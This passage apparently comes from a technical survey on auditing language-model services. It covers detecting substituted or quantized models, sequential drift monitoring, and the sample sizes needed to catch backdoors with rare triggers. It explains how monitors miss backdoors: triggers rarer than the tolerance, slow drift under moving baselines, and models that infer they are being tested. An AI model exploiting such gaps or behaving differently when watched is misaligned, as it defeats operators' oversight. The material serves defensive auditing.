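In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of audit for detecting substitutions a provider might make to save money, such as serving a compressed, or quantized, version of a model. They trained text classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of four models. The classifiers distinguished original from 8-bit versions with 49% to 52% accuracy, no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had distinguished different models about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models of the same series about 80% of the time.

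Benchmark scores were little help either. Llama-3-70B answered 78.2% of questions on the general-knowledge test MMLU correctly, and its 8-bit version answered 77.8%. Detecting a difference this small would take roughly 250,000 independently sampled questions for each version, according to the sample-size formula used for the invoice agent.

Quantization can still be detected when classifiers miss it. A classifier judges one text at a time, whereas Gao and colleagues detected 8-bit compression in some models by comparing many texts. Requests for random strings can also reveal stronger compression. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) present IRIS, an audit based on such requests. They asked Qwen3 models for 16 random bits and marked answers that were unusual for the original 16-bit version. With a threshold that marks about 5% of the original's answers, they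 marked 35% of the 4-bit copy's answers for the smallest model, 74% for the model with 1.7 billion weights, and all of them for the model with 4 billion.

System prompts affect the methods differently. Cai and colleagues found that asking a model its name usually failed to identify it when it had been instructed to claim another identity. LLMmap is more robust because Pasquini and colleagues trained it on answers given under many system prompts. They then tested it on prompts that were not used in training. The test by Miao and colleagues is more sensitive because it checks whether two distributions are exactly equal. When they instructed a genuine DeepSeek model to answer directly, or to use a particular format, it passed at most 1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less sensitive and passed at least 69% of the time under each of the minor changes they tried, such as a neutral system prompt.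 A failure may therefore reflect an added instruction rather than a different model, as with Model Equality Testing.

Hidden reasoning is a bigger problem for one-word fingerprints. Bruckner's method assumes that the visible answer is the first thing the model writes, so the survey excluded models that always reason first, as well as services that used 40 to 60 tokens for a one-word answer without showing why. That rules out some leading models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose reasoning users can't switch off. Miao and colleagues included it at its lowest reasoning setting and could still distinguish it from the others. But the reasoning setting has to match the one used for the reference. Zhang and colleagues' audit flagged a model 61% of the time when only its reasoning effort had changed, compared with 78% when the model itself was different.

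Cai and colleagues conclude that no method based on software alone is reliable against a determined provider. They rate token probabilities as the strongest evidence where a service returns them, but see more promise in trusted execution environments. These are protected areas of a processor that can certify which program and weights they are running. Using one reduced throughput by less than 3% in their test with 64 simultaneous requests. The approach requires suitable hardware and the provider's cooperation.

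### How conversation history changes a fingerprint

Most fingerprints come from new conversations with nothing in them but the test prompt. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, shows that they can fail in longer ones, because a model that continues another model's conversation partly adopts its style. Tian had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write the first four replies of a conversation and another model write the fifth. A text classifier then had to recognize that the fifth reply was not Sonnet's:

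| Model writing the fifth reply | Detected in its own conversation | Detected after Sonnet's replies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97% | 72% |
| MiniMax M3 | 97% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87% | 54% |

The classifier wrongly flagged 6% to 10% of genuine replies. The effect depends on the first model. After replies by GPT-6.1 Sol, the detection rate for DeepSeek fell only from 98% to 92%. Experiments with reworded histories indicate that the cause is mainly style, not copied phrases.

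Random-number prompts still detected every substitute, but they raised a different problem. A long conversation also changes the answers of an honest model. Gemma-3-27B, asked for a random digit, said 3 in 94% of new conversations, but after a long one it said 7 in 77% of cases. Using references from new conversations, Tian measured how often each method flagged an honest model in a long one:

| Method | Honest models wrongly flagged |
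|---|---|
| Random-number prompts | Above 15% for five of nine models: 100% for Gemma-3-27B, 28% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| LLMmap queries | 35% to 100%, depending on the model |
| MMD test | 55% to 100%, depending on the model |

A fairer comparison gives the reference model the same history. In Tian's LINEUP test, the tester sends the whole conversation to the official model four times and ranks the service's reply among the four official ones by how typical it is of the claimed model. If the service is running the claimed model, its reply has a one-in-five chance of being the least typical, so ranking last on one turn is weak evidence of a different model. But its replies would rank last on four turns in a row only once in 625 conversations.

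With four turns per conversation, LINEUP flagged 5.6% of 160 honest conversations and detected 81% of 240 with a substitute. The 16 official replies cost about $0.45 for Sonnet. Both sets of replies must use the same reasoning effort and sampling settings, and Tian recommends collecting them at the same time. In an earlier run with official replies collected two to four days later, the test flagged 3 of 24 honest conversations. This is weak evidence of drift, since a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag at least 3 of 24 about 12% of the time.

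### When only some requests go to another model

A service may also send only a share of its requests to another model, for instance when its main servers are busy. If $P$ is the output distribution of the claimed model, $R$ that of the substitute and $\varepsilon$ the share of requests that the substitute answers, the customer sees the mixture

$$Q = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon R$$

A substituted model is much harder to detect when it supplies only a small share of the answers. Cai and colleagues found that a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test had almost no power when 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit version of the model.

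IRIS treats the share as a quantity to estimate. The tester first collects random strings from the claimed model and from possible substitutes, and trains a classifier on them. A response counts as a "tell" if the classifier finds it unusual for the claimed model. If the claimed model produces tells at rate $a$, the substitute at rate $q$ and the service at rate $f$, the estimated share is

$$\hat\varepsilon = \frac{f-a}{q-a}$$

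Suppose the claimed model produces tells in 5% of responses and the substitute in 65%. A service using only the claimed model would produce about 4 tells in 80 responses. If the tester counts 18, or 22.5%, the estimated share of responses from the substitute is (0.225 − 0.05)/(0.65 − 0.05), or 29%. If the substitute is unknown, replacing its 65% rate with the maximum possible rate, 100%, gives a lower bound of 18%.

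Zhang and colleagues tested this on mixtures of real responses from 17 models, using 80 responses per audit:

| Share answered by the substitute | Detected, substitute in the library | Detected, substitute not in the library |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (false alarms) | 2% | 3% |
| 5% | 11% | 14% |
| 10% | 30% | 32% |
| 20% | 67% | 61% |
| 30% | 85% | 78% |
| 50% | 96% | 91% |

A tester can detect a substitution without knowing which model was substituted, because a tell is defined by the claimed model. But the method recognized only 19% of responses from models outside its library as unknown, so a tester should treat any name it gives with caution.

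The figures for known substitutes cover 218 of the 272 possible pairs of models. Zhang and colleagues excluded the other 54 because the substitute produced too few extra tells. Many of these pairs were close relatives, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini, which a provider might plausibly swap to save money. Although the average false-alarm rate was low, the rate was above 5% for 7.8% of pairs and reached 56% for one. A more cautious test lowered the average to 0.65% and the power at a 30% share from 85% to 78%, but one pair still had a false-alarm rate of 39%.

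The calculation also assumes that the service chooses a model independently for each request, but real services may send long runs of requests to the same model. When Zhang and colleagues simulated runs averaging 16 requests, power for one pair fell from 100% to 77%, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true share only 35% of the time. Spreading the audit over several days would help because it would cover more separate runs.

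Miao and colleagues also estimate the share of answers that came from each model, by finding the mixture of two known models that best fits the answers. In simulations with an even mixture, the typical error was 6 percentage points with 250 requests and 3 with 1,000. They note that the estimate applies only to the requests in the audit, and that a service that chooses a model based on a request's content may treat ordinary customers differently.

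### Why a correct identity does not rule out a backdoor

A fingerprint that still matches a model after further training can also match after training that installs a backdoor. LLMmap sometimes confuses Llama-3-70B-Instruct with Smaug, a version that another company openly retrained, and a backdoor that affects only triggered inputs could change ordinary answers far less than that retraining did. Random-number prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so a backdoored model could answer them as the original would. Miao and colleagues list malicious further training among the risks of buying through resellers, but their test checks behavior on a few prompts and can't verify the weights.

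Verifying the weights exactly would detect any later tampering, but not a backdoor already present when the developer released the model, because the trusted reference would contain it too. At best, confirming the model's identity means that earlier safety tests of that model also apply to this service, and those tests may never have included the backdoor's trigger.

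## Monitoring over time with controlled false alarms

A model that matches its baseline today may change next month, so an operator has to keep testing, and each test can raise a false alarm. If the operator of the invoice agent tests it daily at a false-alarm rate of 5% and the agent never changes, the tests will raise about 18 false alarms a year, with a 51% chance of at least one in the first two weeks.

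Testing after every new output causes even more false alarms. *Who Drifted* examines the common practice of repeating a 5% test on a rolling window whenever a new score arrives. This practice raised an alarm on 75% of unchanged data streams from one dataset and 67% from another. When a stream did change, 16 of 60 alarms on the first dataset came before the change.

### Stricter thresholds

The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted 5% among the year's 365 tests, which leaves about 0.014% for each. The chance of any false alarm during the year is then at most 5%, but each test loses power. With 770 runs per sample, the daily test would detect a rise in skipped confirmations from 1% to 3% only about 16% of the time, instead of 80%. Restoring the power to 80% would take about 2,120 runs per sample every day.

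A lasting change gets another chance of detection each day, but each test uses only that day's data, so ten days of slightly high skip rates are no stronger evidence than one. The limit on false alarms also covers only 365 tests. A sequential test avoids both problems, because it accumulates evidence across days and the operator can check it as often as they like without exceeding the false-alarm rate.

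### Testing by betting

Many recent sequential tests track the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the system has changed. Before each output, the gambler chooses a bet, which can depend on earlier outputs but not on the next one. The output then multiplies the gambler's wealth by some factor. Bets are allowed only if this factor averages at most 1 when the system has not changed, so the gambler cannot expect to profit in that case. A large gain is therefore evidence of a change.

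The gambler's wealth is an example of an e-process. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, define an e-process as a sequence of non-negative numbers $W_1, W_2, \dots$ whose expected value is at most 1 at whatever moment the tester decides to stop, provided that nothing has changed. Ville's inequality limits how often such a sequence can grow large by luck:

$$P\left(W_t \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha} \text{ for some } t\right) \le \alpha$$

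For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the operator can raise an alarm when the gambler's wealth reaches $1/\alpha = 20$. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching that amount, and that this happens with probability $p$ when the system is unchanged. The expected wealth on stopping is then at least $20p$. It cannot exceed 1, so $p$ is at most 1/20. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) explains that this limit holds however long the game continues. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is 100.

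### A bet on skipped confirmations

Suppose the operator knows that the unchanged invoice agent skips confirmation in 1% of runs and wants to detect a rise to 3%. A good bet is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the outcome at the 3% rate divided by its probability at the 1% rate. A skip multiplies the wealth by 0.03/0.01 = 3, and a run without a skip multiplies it by 0.97/0.99 ≈ 0.98. The bet is fair because the average factor for an unchanged agent is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 0.97/0.99 = 1.

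If the rate has risen to 3%, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

$$0.03 \ln 3 + 0.97 \ln\frac{0.97}{0.99} \approx 0.013$$

per run. Reaching 20 requires growth of ln 20 ≈ 3.0, so the alarm takes roughly 230 runs on average. The true figure is nearer 260, because the wealth triples at a skip and usually jumps past 20. Individual cases vary widely, and three skips within the first 17 runs would be enough.

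This is far fewer than the 770 runs per sample of the fixed-size comparison, but much of the reduction comes from assuming that the operator knows the old rate exactly. The bet also depends on a guess about the new rate. If the rate rises only to 2%, the same bet takes about 1,500 runs, and if it rises to below 1.8%, the wealth tends to shrink. The monitor could therefore miss a rise to 1.7%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem by reporting how large a drift could still be hidden whenever a test finds none.

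The calculation also assumes independent runs. Xie notes that users adapt to earlier answers and retrieval sources change, so records of real use may not be independent. Repeated runs on a probe set, with the agent's memory reset each time, come much closer to independence.

### The behavioral shift audit

Richter and colleagues built a test that needs neither a known baseline rate nor a guess about the change. For each new prompt, the tester does the following:

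1. Send the prompt to both the baseline model and the current one.
2. Give each answer a behavior score.
3. Pass both scores through a small neural network φ, trained only on earlier prompts, and calculate the betting factor.
4. Multiply the wealth by this factor, and raise an alarm if the wealth reaches 20.
5. Retrain the network on all the scores so far.

With $b$ for the baseline model's score and $b'$ for the current model's, the factor is

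$$S = \frac{1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

where ε is the tolerance. With a tolerance of zero, the denominator is 1. If the models behave identically, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average, so the factor averages 1 whatever the network has learned. A badly trained network makes the test slow but doesn't raise the false-alarm rate.

For the invoice agent, suppose the score is 1 for a skip and 0 otherwise, and the network has learned φ(1) = −0.4 and φ(0) = 0. The wealth grows by 40% when only the current agent skips, falls by 40% when only the baseline agent skips, and otherwise stays the same. If the baseline agent skips in 1% of runs and the current agent in 3%, the wealth takes about 600 pairs of runs to reach 20, in addition to the runs needed to learn the bet.

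In the earlier experiment with models that had lost their safety training, versions further from the original took fewer samples to detect. Adding random noise to the toxicity scores slowed detection but did not lower the final detection rates.

The researchers also repeated an ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test after every batch of 25 samples from unchanged models. It raised a false alarm in 2 of 24 trials for two of the three models, while the betting test did so in at most 1 of 24. The difference is in the expected direction, but 24 trials are too few to establish it.

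In another experiment, they trained five versions of Llama 3 8B, each on a different group of tasks unrelated to toxicity, such as mathematics or translation. All five became more toxic. They first set the tolerance to 0.0038, the distance they measured when they changed only the original model's sampling settings. The test detected all five versions in every trial of 4,000 samples. As they raised the tolerance toward 0.076, the distance to a model trained to refuse less, detection rates fell.

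In the translation experiments, the results depended heavily on the tolerance. Richter and colleagues set it to the difference made by adding a few worked examples to the prompt. This difference was small for Llama 3 8B (0.0072), and after 100 samples the test distinguished Llama from Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model that translates much better, in nearly all trials. The difference was much larger for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 (0.0604). With that tolerance, the test found no significant difference from Aya-23-35B in any of ten trials of up to 600 samples, although the Aya model's average translation score was about 55% higher.

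### What a tolerance hides

The audit measures the distance between two models as the largest gap in average φ that any permitted network can produce:

$$D = \sup_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(b) - \phi(b')\right]$$

Every permitted φ stays between −q and q, where q is less than 1/2. Suppose the current model has a backdoor that the baseline model lacks, and the trigger appears in a share $r$ of the prompts. On all other prompts the models behave identically, so those prompts contribute nothing to the gap. On prompts with the trigger, the gap is at most 2q. Therefore

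$$D \le 2qr < r$$

If the trigger rate is no higher than the tolerance, the distance is below the tolerance too, and the test treats the system as unchanged. The test then has at most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm, even after a million samples and however harmful the triggered behavior is. This applies to triggers that appear in fewer than about one prompt in 263 at a tolerance of 0.0038, and in up to one prompt in 13 at a tolerance of 0.076.

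A trigger rate $r$ slightly above the tolerance is not enough either. Even in the most favorable case, where the baseline model never shows the behavior and the current model always shows it when triggered, a triggered prompt can at most double the wealth before the division by $e^{\varepsilon}$. The logarithm of the wealth therefore grows by less than $r \ln 2 - \varepsilon$ per prompt, so reliable detection requires $r$ to be more than 1.44 times the tolerance. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the test for isolated changes such as backdoors.

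A test with zero tolerance can in principle detect rare triggers if they occur in the prompts and affect the score, but it may need a very large sample. It is also sensitive to harmless changes. Monitoring groups of prompts separately, as with the foreign-currency invoices, can reduce this trade-off. In *Who Drifted*, a pooled monitor never detected a mild fall in quality confined to one topic, even when an expensive scoring model checked 30% of the outputs, but separate monitors for each topic did. *A Calibrated Instrument* similarly found that a single overall score would have missed a drift concentrated in a few dimensions.

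Monitoring groups separately adds little delay in a betting test. With ten groups, the operator raises each group's threshold from 20 to 200 to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. For the bet on skipped confirmations, this increases the average number of runs in the affected group before an alarm from about 230 to about 400.

### Late changes and CUSUM

A gambler who bets against an unchanged system usually loses money. In the example with known rates, the logarithm of the wealth falls by an average of 0.009 per unchanged run, so after 1,000 runs $1 typically shrinks to about a hundredth of a cent. If the skip rate then rises to 3%, the gambler needs about 700 runs just to win back the losses. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) calls this a well-known disadvantage of tests that accumulate wealth from the start.

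CUSUM, a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, avoids this by giving the gambler a fresh dollar whenever the wealth falls below $1. With $L_n$ for the betting factor of run $n$, the CUSUM statistic is

$$M_n = L_n \cdot \max(M_{n-1}, 1)$$

The fresh money weakens the guarantee. With unlimited refills, the gambler will eventually pass any threshold by luck, so a false alarm is certain. The tester instead controls the average time until the first one. Shin and colleagues prove that with a threshold of $c$, this average is at least $c$ observations. An operator who processes 100 invoices a day and accepts one false alarm a year could set the threshold at 36,500.

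Restarting can also preserve the stronger guarantee. Instead of handing out fresh dollars, the gambler divides the original dollar among bets that start at different times, for example with a stake of $1/(t(t+1))$ for the bet that starts at run $t$. These stakes add up to $1, so Ville's inequality still applies to the total. A bet that starts just after the change has lost nothing, although its stake is small. The table gives approximate delays, in runs, after a rise from 1% to 3%:

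| Unchanged runs before the change | One bet since launch | Divided stakes | CUSUM, threshold 36,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 230 | 280 | 800 |
| 1,000 | 930 | 980 | 800 |
| 36,500 (one year) | 25,800 | 1,820 | 800 |

The single bet and the divided stakes each have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. If the change came after a quiet year, the single bet would take more than eight months to detect it, compared with about 18 days for divided stakes and eight days for CUSUM. The figures for divided stakes count only the most successful single bet, so the real delays would be somewhat shorter.

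In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) measured the same effect in an existing betting method, whose median delay grew about ninefold when the change came after 4,000 unchanged samples. Their own method, which restarts bets with carefully chosen stakes, detected changes two to five times faster after 4,000 to 8,000 unchanged samples. They also prove that if a method keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a fixed limit, its delay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of samples before the change.

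An average time to a false alarm can mislead because the actual times vary widely. *Retrain or not retrain* simulated the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, a relative of CUSUM that adds up the restarted bets instead of taking the largest. With a target average of one million observations, a quarter of the false alarms came within 320,000. At that ratio, a quarter of monitors with a target average of one year would raise a false alarm within four months.

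The guarantee for CUSUM itself is conservative, so a tester with plenty of data from the unchanged system can simulate false alarms and choose a lower threshold. That threshold may not suit another system. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) set CUSUM thresholds on conversations with GPT-4o mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. The method detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations with one model and 1 of 18 with the other.

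*Who Drifted* compared a calibrated CUSUM-type detector with a betting test on a subtle real change, an update of a scoring model from one version to the next. Both kept false alarms below 10%. The CUSUM-type detector caught the change in 8% of streams on one dataset and 40% on the other, while the betting test caught it in 97% and 83%. But the change came after only about 60 observations, too early for the betting test to have lost much wealth. The results could well be different if the change came after a long quiet period.

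### Stability Monitor

Leshin and colleagues apply sequential testing to commercial services in a system called Stability Monitor. Every few hours, it sends a fixed set of prompts many times each and represents the first token of every answer as a vector, so that related tokens lie close together. For each prompt, it compares the new vectors with the baseline's by their energy distance:

$$E = 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert$$

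$X$ and $X'$ are vectors from two baseline answers, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are vectors from two later ones. The energy distance is large when answers from different periods are further apart than answers from the same period. If there are only two possible tokens, one unit apart, and the share of one falls from 90% to 70%, the energy distance is 2 × 0.34 − 0.18 − 0.42 = 0.08. This equals the MMD in the earlier example with two answers. The distance would be smaller if the tokens were closer together, so replacing a word with a near-synonym counts for less than replacing it with an unrelated word.

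The system adds up the distances for all prompts and obtains a p-value by shuffling labels. To combine the p-values from successive checks, it converts each one into an e-value, which is the payoff of a single bet and averages at most 1 when nothing has changed. *E-values* (2019) discusses ways to do this conversion. One is $1/(2\sqrt{p})$, which turns a p-value of 1% into an e-value of 5 and a p-value of 50% into an e-value of 0.71.

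Leshin and colleagues tested the system on models they hosted themselves, with hourly checks. It detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and 8-bit compression at the first check after each change. It needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, which shows the value of accumulating weak evidence. There were no false alarms, but the experiment had only a few checks before each change, so it provides little evidence about the false-alarm rate over months of monitoring.

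If every comparison reuses the same baseline sample and that sample happens to be unusual, every comparison will tend to show a difference, and multiplying the e-values would treat one accident as repeated evidence. Leshin and colleagues do not specify how they combine the e-values or allow for this. Liu, Prinster and Orabona rank each new score among the baseline scores and deduct a penalty from every bet to cover the baseline's sampling error. With their simplest penalty, 1,000 baseline outputs and 95% confidence in the baseline, a bet gains on average only if the new outputs' average rank is more than 4.3 percentage points from the middle. A finite baseline therefore acts much like a tolerance for small changes. The audit by Richter and colleagues avoids the problem by taking new samples from the baseline model for each prompt, but this requires continued access to that model.

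The field results depend on what counts as a change. Parasail's hardware switch was a single event, but the nearly constant alarms about DeepInfra's Kimi K2 service may reflect requests going to a varying mix of machines. Because each alarm resets the baseline, such a service can keep setting off alarms without any update to the model. Leshin and colleagues note that this kind of variation makes it hard to distinguish a change from permanent instability.

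### Agents that are supposed to change

Some agents store what they learn, so their behavior should change. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) studied such agents with control charts, a tool from factory quality control that raises an alarm when a measurement is more than a set number of standard deviations from the baseline average. They simulated five agents that exchanged answers to 50 questions. The correct answers to ten of the questions changed over time, so the agents had to keep learning.

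With a fixed baseline, the chart raised repeated false alarms as the agents learned. A moving baseline of the latest 200 steps largely avoided them. Helm and colleagues then made one agent give a planted answer increasingly often, up to 75% of the time. The chart with the moving baseline clearly detected this increase when it took 10 steps. When it took 800 steps, the baseline moved with the behavior and the measurements stayed mostly within the limits. In this slower attack, the other agents' accuracy declined gradually and settled lower than after the sudden one.

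For example, suppose a measurement drifts upward by 0.005 standard deviations per step, and we compare it with the average of the last 200 steps. That average lags about 100 steps behind, so the measurement is only half a standard deviation above it. With an alarm limit of three standard deviations, the chance of an alarm at each step rises only from about 0.3% to 0.6%. But after 800 steps the measurement has moved four standard deviations from where it began, and an alarm with a fixed baseline would go off on most steps.

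A chart with a moving baseline has only a limited time to detect even a sudden change. Helm and colleagues prove that once the window contains only data from after the change, the chance of an alarm falls back to the false-alarm rate. CUSUM has the same weakness if its reference comes from recent data. The log-probability survey by Chauvin and colleagues has it too. It compared each day's responses with those of the day before, so it would have missed a slow drift.

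Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and detect every adversary. They have proved only that a moving baseline can miss slow attacks, under assumptions that include independent measurements. An operator can reduce this conflict by choosing a separate baseline for each behavior. The invoice agent should learn about new suppliers, so a moving baseline suits the mix of suppliers it pays. Nothing it learns should make it skip confirmations more often, so the skip rate can keep its original baseline.

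## Calculating the samples needed to catch a rare trigger

If the invoice agent skips confirmation only for one supplier, tests cannot reveal the backdoor until one of them includes that supplier's name. The number of tests needed depends on the trigger rate, which is the share of inputs that contain the trigger, and on whether the operator can recognize the misbehavior from a single run.

### Seeing the misbehavior once

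Suppose the trigger appears in a share $r$ of test inputs and always causes the misbehavior, and the operator always recognizes it. A random input lacks the trigger with probability $1-r$, so $n$ independent inputs all lack it with probability $(1-r)^n$. For a 95% chance of at least one sighting, this probability must be at most 5%:

$$(1-r)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

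The approximation holds because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − r) is close to −r when r is small. The exact answer is 299 inputs at a trigger rate of 1% and 2,995 at 0.1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) also gives the figure of 299 for tests of harmful outputs. At a rate of 0.1%, the first trigger arrives after 1,000 inputs on average, but an operator who tests exactly 1,000 has a 37% chance of seeing none. For a 99% chance of seeing at least one trigger, the 3 in the approximation becomes 4.6.

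If a triggered input leads to misbehavior only half the time, the operator needs 6/r inputs. The probability can be far lower. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a well-aligned model that might answer a particular prompt unsafely one time in a million. A tester who already had that prompt would still need about 3 million answers to it.

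The rule also assumes independent inputs, so a thousand invoices generated from one template provide much less evidence than a thousand independent ones. Kaur describes a more serious failure, in which a model infers that it is being tested and adopts one cautious policy for the whole test. More prompts then add little information, because every response depends on the same inference.

### What a clean result rules out

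The same equation gives an upper bound after a test with no sightings. With 95% confidence, the rate of recognizable misbehavior among inputs like those tested is at most

$$r_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this bound for small medical trials. In its example, up to 31% of patients permanently lose some hearing after a first dose of the cancer drug cisplatin. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the rate with that treatment is below 31% with 90% confidence (the exact bound is 28%). Drug regulators use the 3/n version, known as the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it is also used to assign a frequency to side effects that doctors report only after a drug is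 on the market.

*PosteriorBench* (2026) points out that users call a model more often, and with more varied inputs, than its testers did, so behavior too rare to appear in testing can still occur after release. After 3,000 clean tests, the misbehavior rate could still be 0.1%, or 1,000 cases a day for a service that handles a million requests daily. Testers can sometimes estimate much lower rates by raising the temperature or using rare-event methods, such as those discussed in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026).

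The 95% is not the probability that the system is safe, which also depends on how likely a backdoor was before the test. Suppose an operator initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent has a backdoor with a trigger rate of 0.1%. After 3,000 clean tests, that estimate should fall to about 0.5%. After 520 clean tests, the number of prompts in the AdvBench collection of harmful requests, it should fall only to about 6%.

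Kaur examines the harder problem of whether a clean result can show that a developer has halved the rate of some harm. If the old rate was 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely at the halved rate as at the old one, which is strong evidence. If the old rate was 0.1%, it is only 1.3 times as likely. For harms rarer than about one in 72,000, even 100,000 clean tests would be less than twice as likely at the halved rate as at the old one. Kaur concludes that for such harms, developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

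### Misbehavior that looks ordinary

The 3/r rule doesn't apply when the misbehavior resembles something the system often does anyway. Suppose a customer-service agent rejects 10% of refund claims for good reasons, and a backdoor makes it reject every claim that contains the trigger. A single rejection is no evidence of a backdoor, so the operator must detect a rise in the rejection rate from 10% to 10% + 0.9r. The increase is 0.9r rather than r because a tenth of the triggered claims would have been rejected anyway. At a trigger rate of 1%, the new rejection rate is 10.9%.

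When r is small, the two samples have nearly the same variance, and the sample-size formula used for the invoice agent simplifies to

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.960+0.842)^2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}{(0.9\,r)^2} \approx \frac{1.74}{r^2}$$

Since r is squared, a trigger that is ten times rarer takes a hundred times as many samples:

| Trigger rate | Recognizable misbehavior: inputs for a 95% chance of one sighting | Ordinary-looking misbehavior: outputs per sample for 80% power |
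|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 17,400 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 1.74 million |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 174 million |

Without the simplification, the first two figures in the last column would be 18,100 and 1.75 million. The table understates the difference between the two cases because the last column gives the size of each of two samples and assumes a lower chance of detection. Detecting a trigger rate of 1% with 95% power would take about 28,900 outputs per sample.

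The figures for ordinary-looking misbehavior also depend on a baseline from a system without the backdoor, an otherwise identical mix of claims in both samples, independent runs, an operator who already knows to count rejections, and a test with no tolerance for small changes. As before, the calculation assumes that the trigger always works. If it works half the time, the number of inputs needed to catch recognizable misbehavior doubles, but the number needed for ordinary-looking misbehavior rises fivefold, to about 88,000 per sample at a trigger rate of 1%.

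An increase in a behavior is easier to detect when the behavior is rarer in normal use. If the invoice agent normally skips confirmation in 1% of runs, detecting a backdoor with a trigger rate of 0.1% takes about 166,000 runs per sample instead of 1.74 million. The same calculation applies if the operator only counts flags from a checker that wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs. Detecting misbehavior that a perfect checker would reveal in 3,000 outputs then takes 166,000 outputs per sample.

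Giving both versions the same prompts may help a great deal. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* shows that this reduces the variance of a comparison more when the same prompts are easy or hard for both versions. If the refund agent always rejects the same 10% of claims, a triggered claim that used to pass and now fails is conclusive evidence of a change, and about 330 claims are enough at a trigger rate of 1%. If the agent instead rejects each claim at random with a probability of 10%, using the same claims doesn't help at all. Real agents are somewhere between these two cases.

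### Why the two cases differ so much

Total variation distance does not explain the gap. It is r for the recognizable misbehavior and 0.9r for the ordinary-looking kind, so the two cases look almost equally difficult by that measure. A better guide is the squared Hellinger distance:

$$h^2(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y \left(\sqrt{P(y)} - \sqrt{Q(y)}\right)^2$$

This distance gives more weight to a small change in an outcome's probability if the outcome was rare before. According to *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026), the number of samples needed to tell two known distributions apart is $1/h^2$, up to a constant factor. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) extends this type of result to tests whose false-alarm and miss rates differ. $h^2$ is about r/2 for recognizable misbehavior and about 1.1r² for the refund agent. At a trigger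 rate of 0.1%, $1/h^2$ is therefore 2,000 for recognizable misbehavior and about 890,000 for the refund agent, the same order of magnitude as the numbers in the table.

Experiments with substituted models show the same contrast. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, studies providers that secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model. Its method requires the claimed model's weights. It scores how improbable each answer's tokens are under that model, compared with the model's typical output, and counts the answers that score more than three standard deviations too high. With 200 requests, 10% of them answered by a substitute, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An MMD test and a rank-based test had no power in the two settings where they were compared directly with this method.

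Part of the difference arises because the researchers set the alarm thresholds high enough to tolerate legitimate differences in temperature, system prompts and similar settings, which lowers the power of tests sensitive to the whole distribution. Counting surprising answers also fails when the substitute's answers look ordinary. In one setting with long answers, the substitute was the previous release of the claimed Qwen model, served by its own developer. API-TAIL never detected it at a 10% share, even with 400 requests.

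### How a trigger dilutes the MMD

A rare trigger also shrinks the MMD, and the amount depends on where the trigger is. It could be outside the prompt, for instance in the date or the user's account, and so affect a share r of the answers to every prompt. With $P$ for the normal output distribution and $R$ for the distribution under the trigger, the later samples come from the mixture $Q = (1-r)P + rR$. Every probability then moves only a fraction r of the way from $P$ to $R$. Since the MMD squares these differences,

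$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = r^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,R)$$

In the earlier example, a system answers a prompt with A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. If it always answers B under the trigger, the squared MMD between normal and triggered answers is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 with the exact-match kernel. If the trigger affects only 1% of the answers, the share of A falls from 90% to 89.1%, and the squared MMD is 0.000162. The same dilution helps explain why the MMD test of Cai and colleagues lost nearly all its power when 20% of the answers came from a compressed model, which left only 4% of the original squared distance.

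If the trigger is in the text of some probe prompts, the dilution is much milder. The test by Gao and colleagues averages the squared MMD over all prompts, so if a share r of them contain the trigger,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2_{\text{probe set}} = r\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,R)$$

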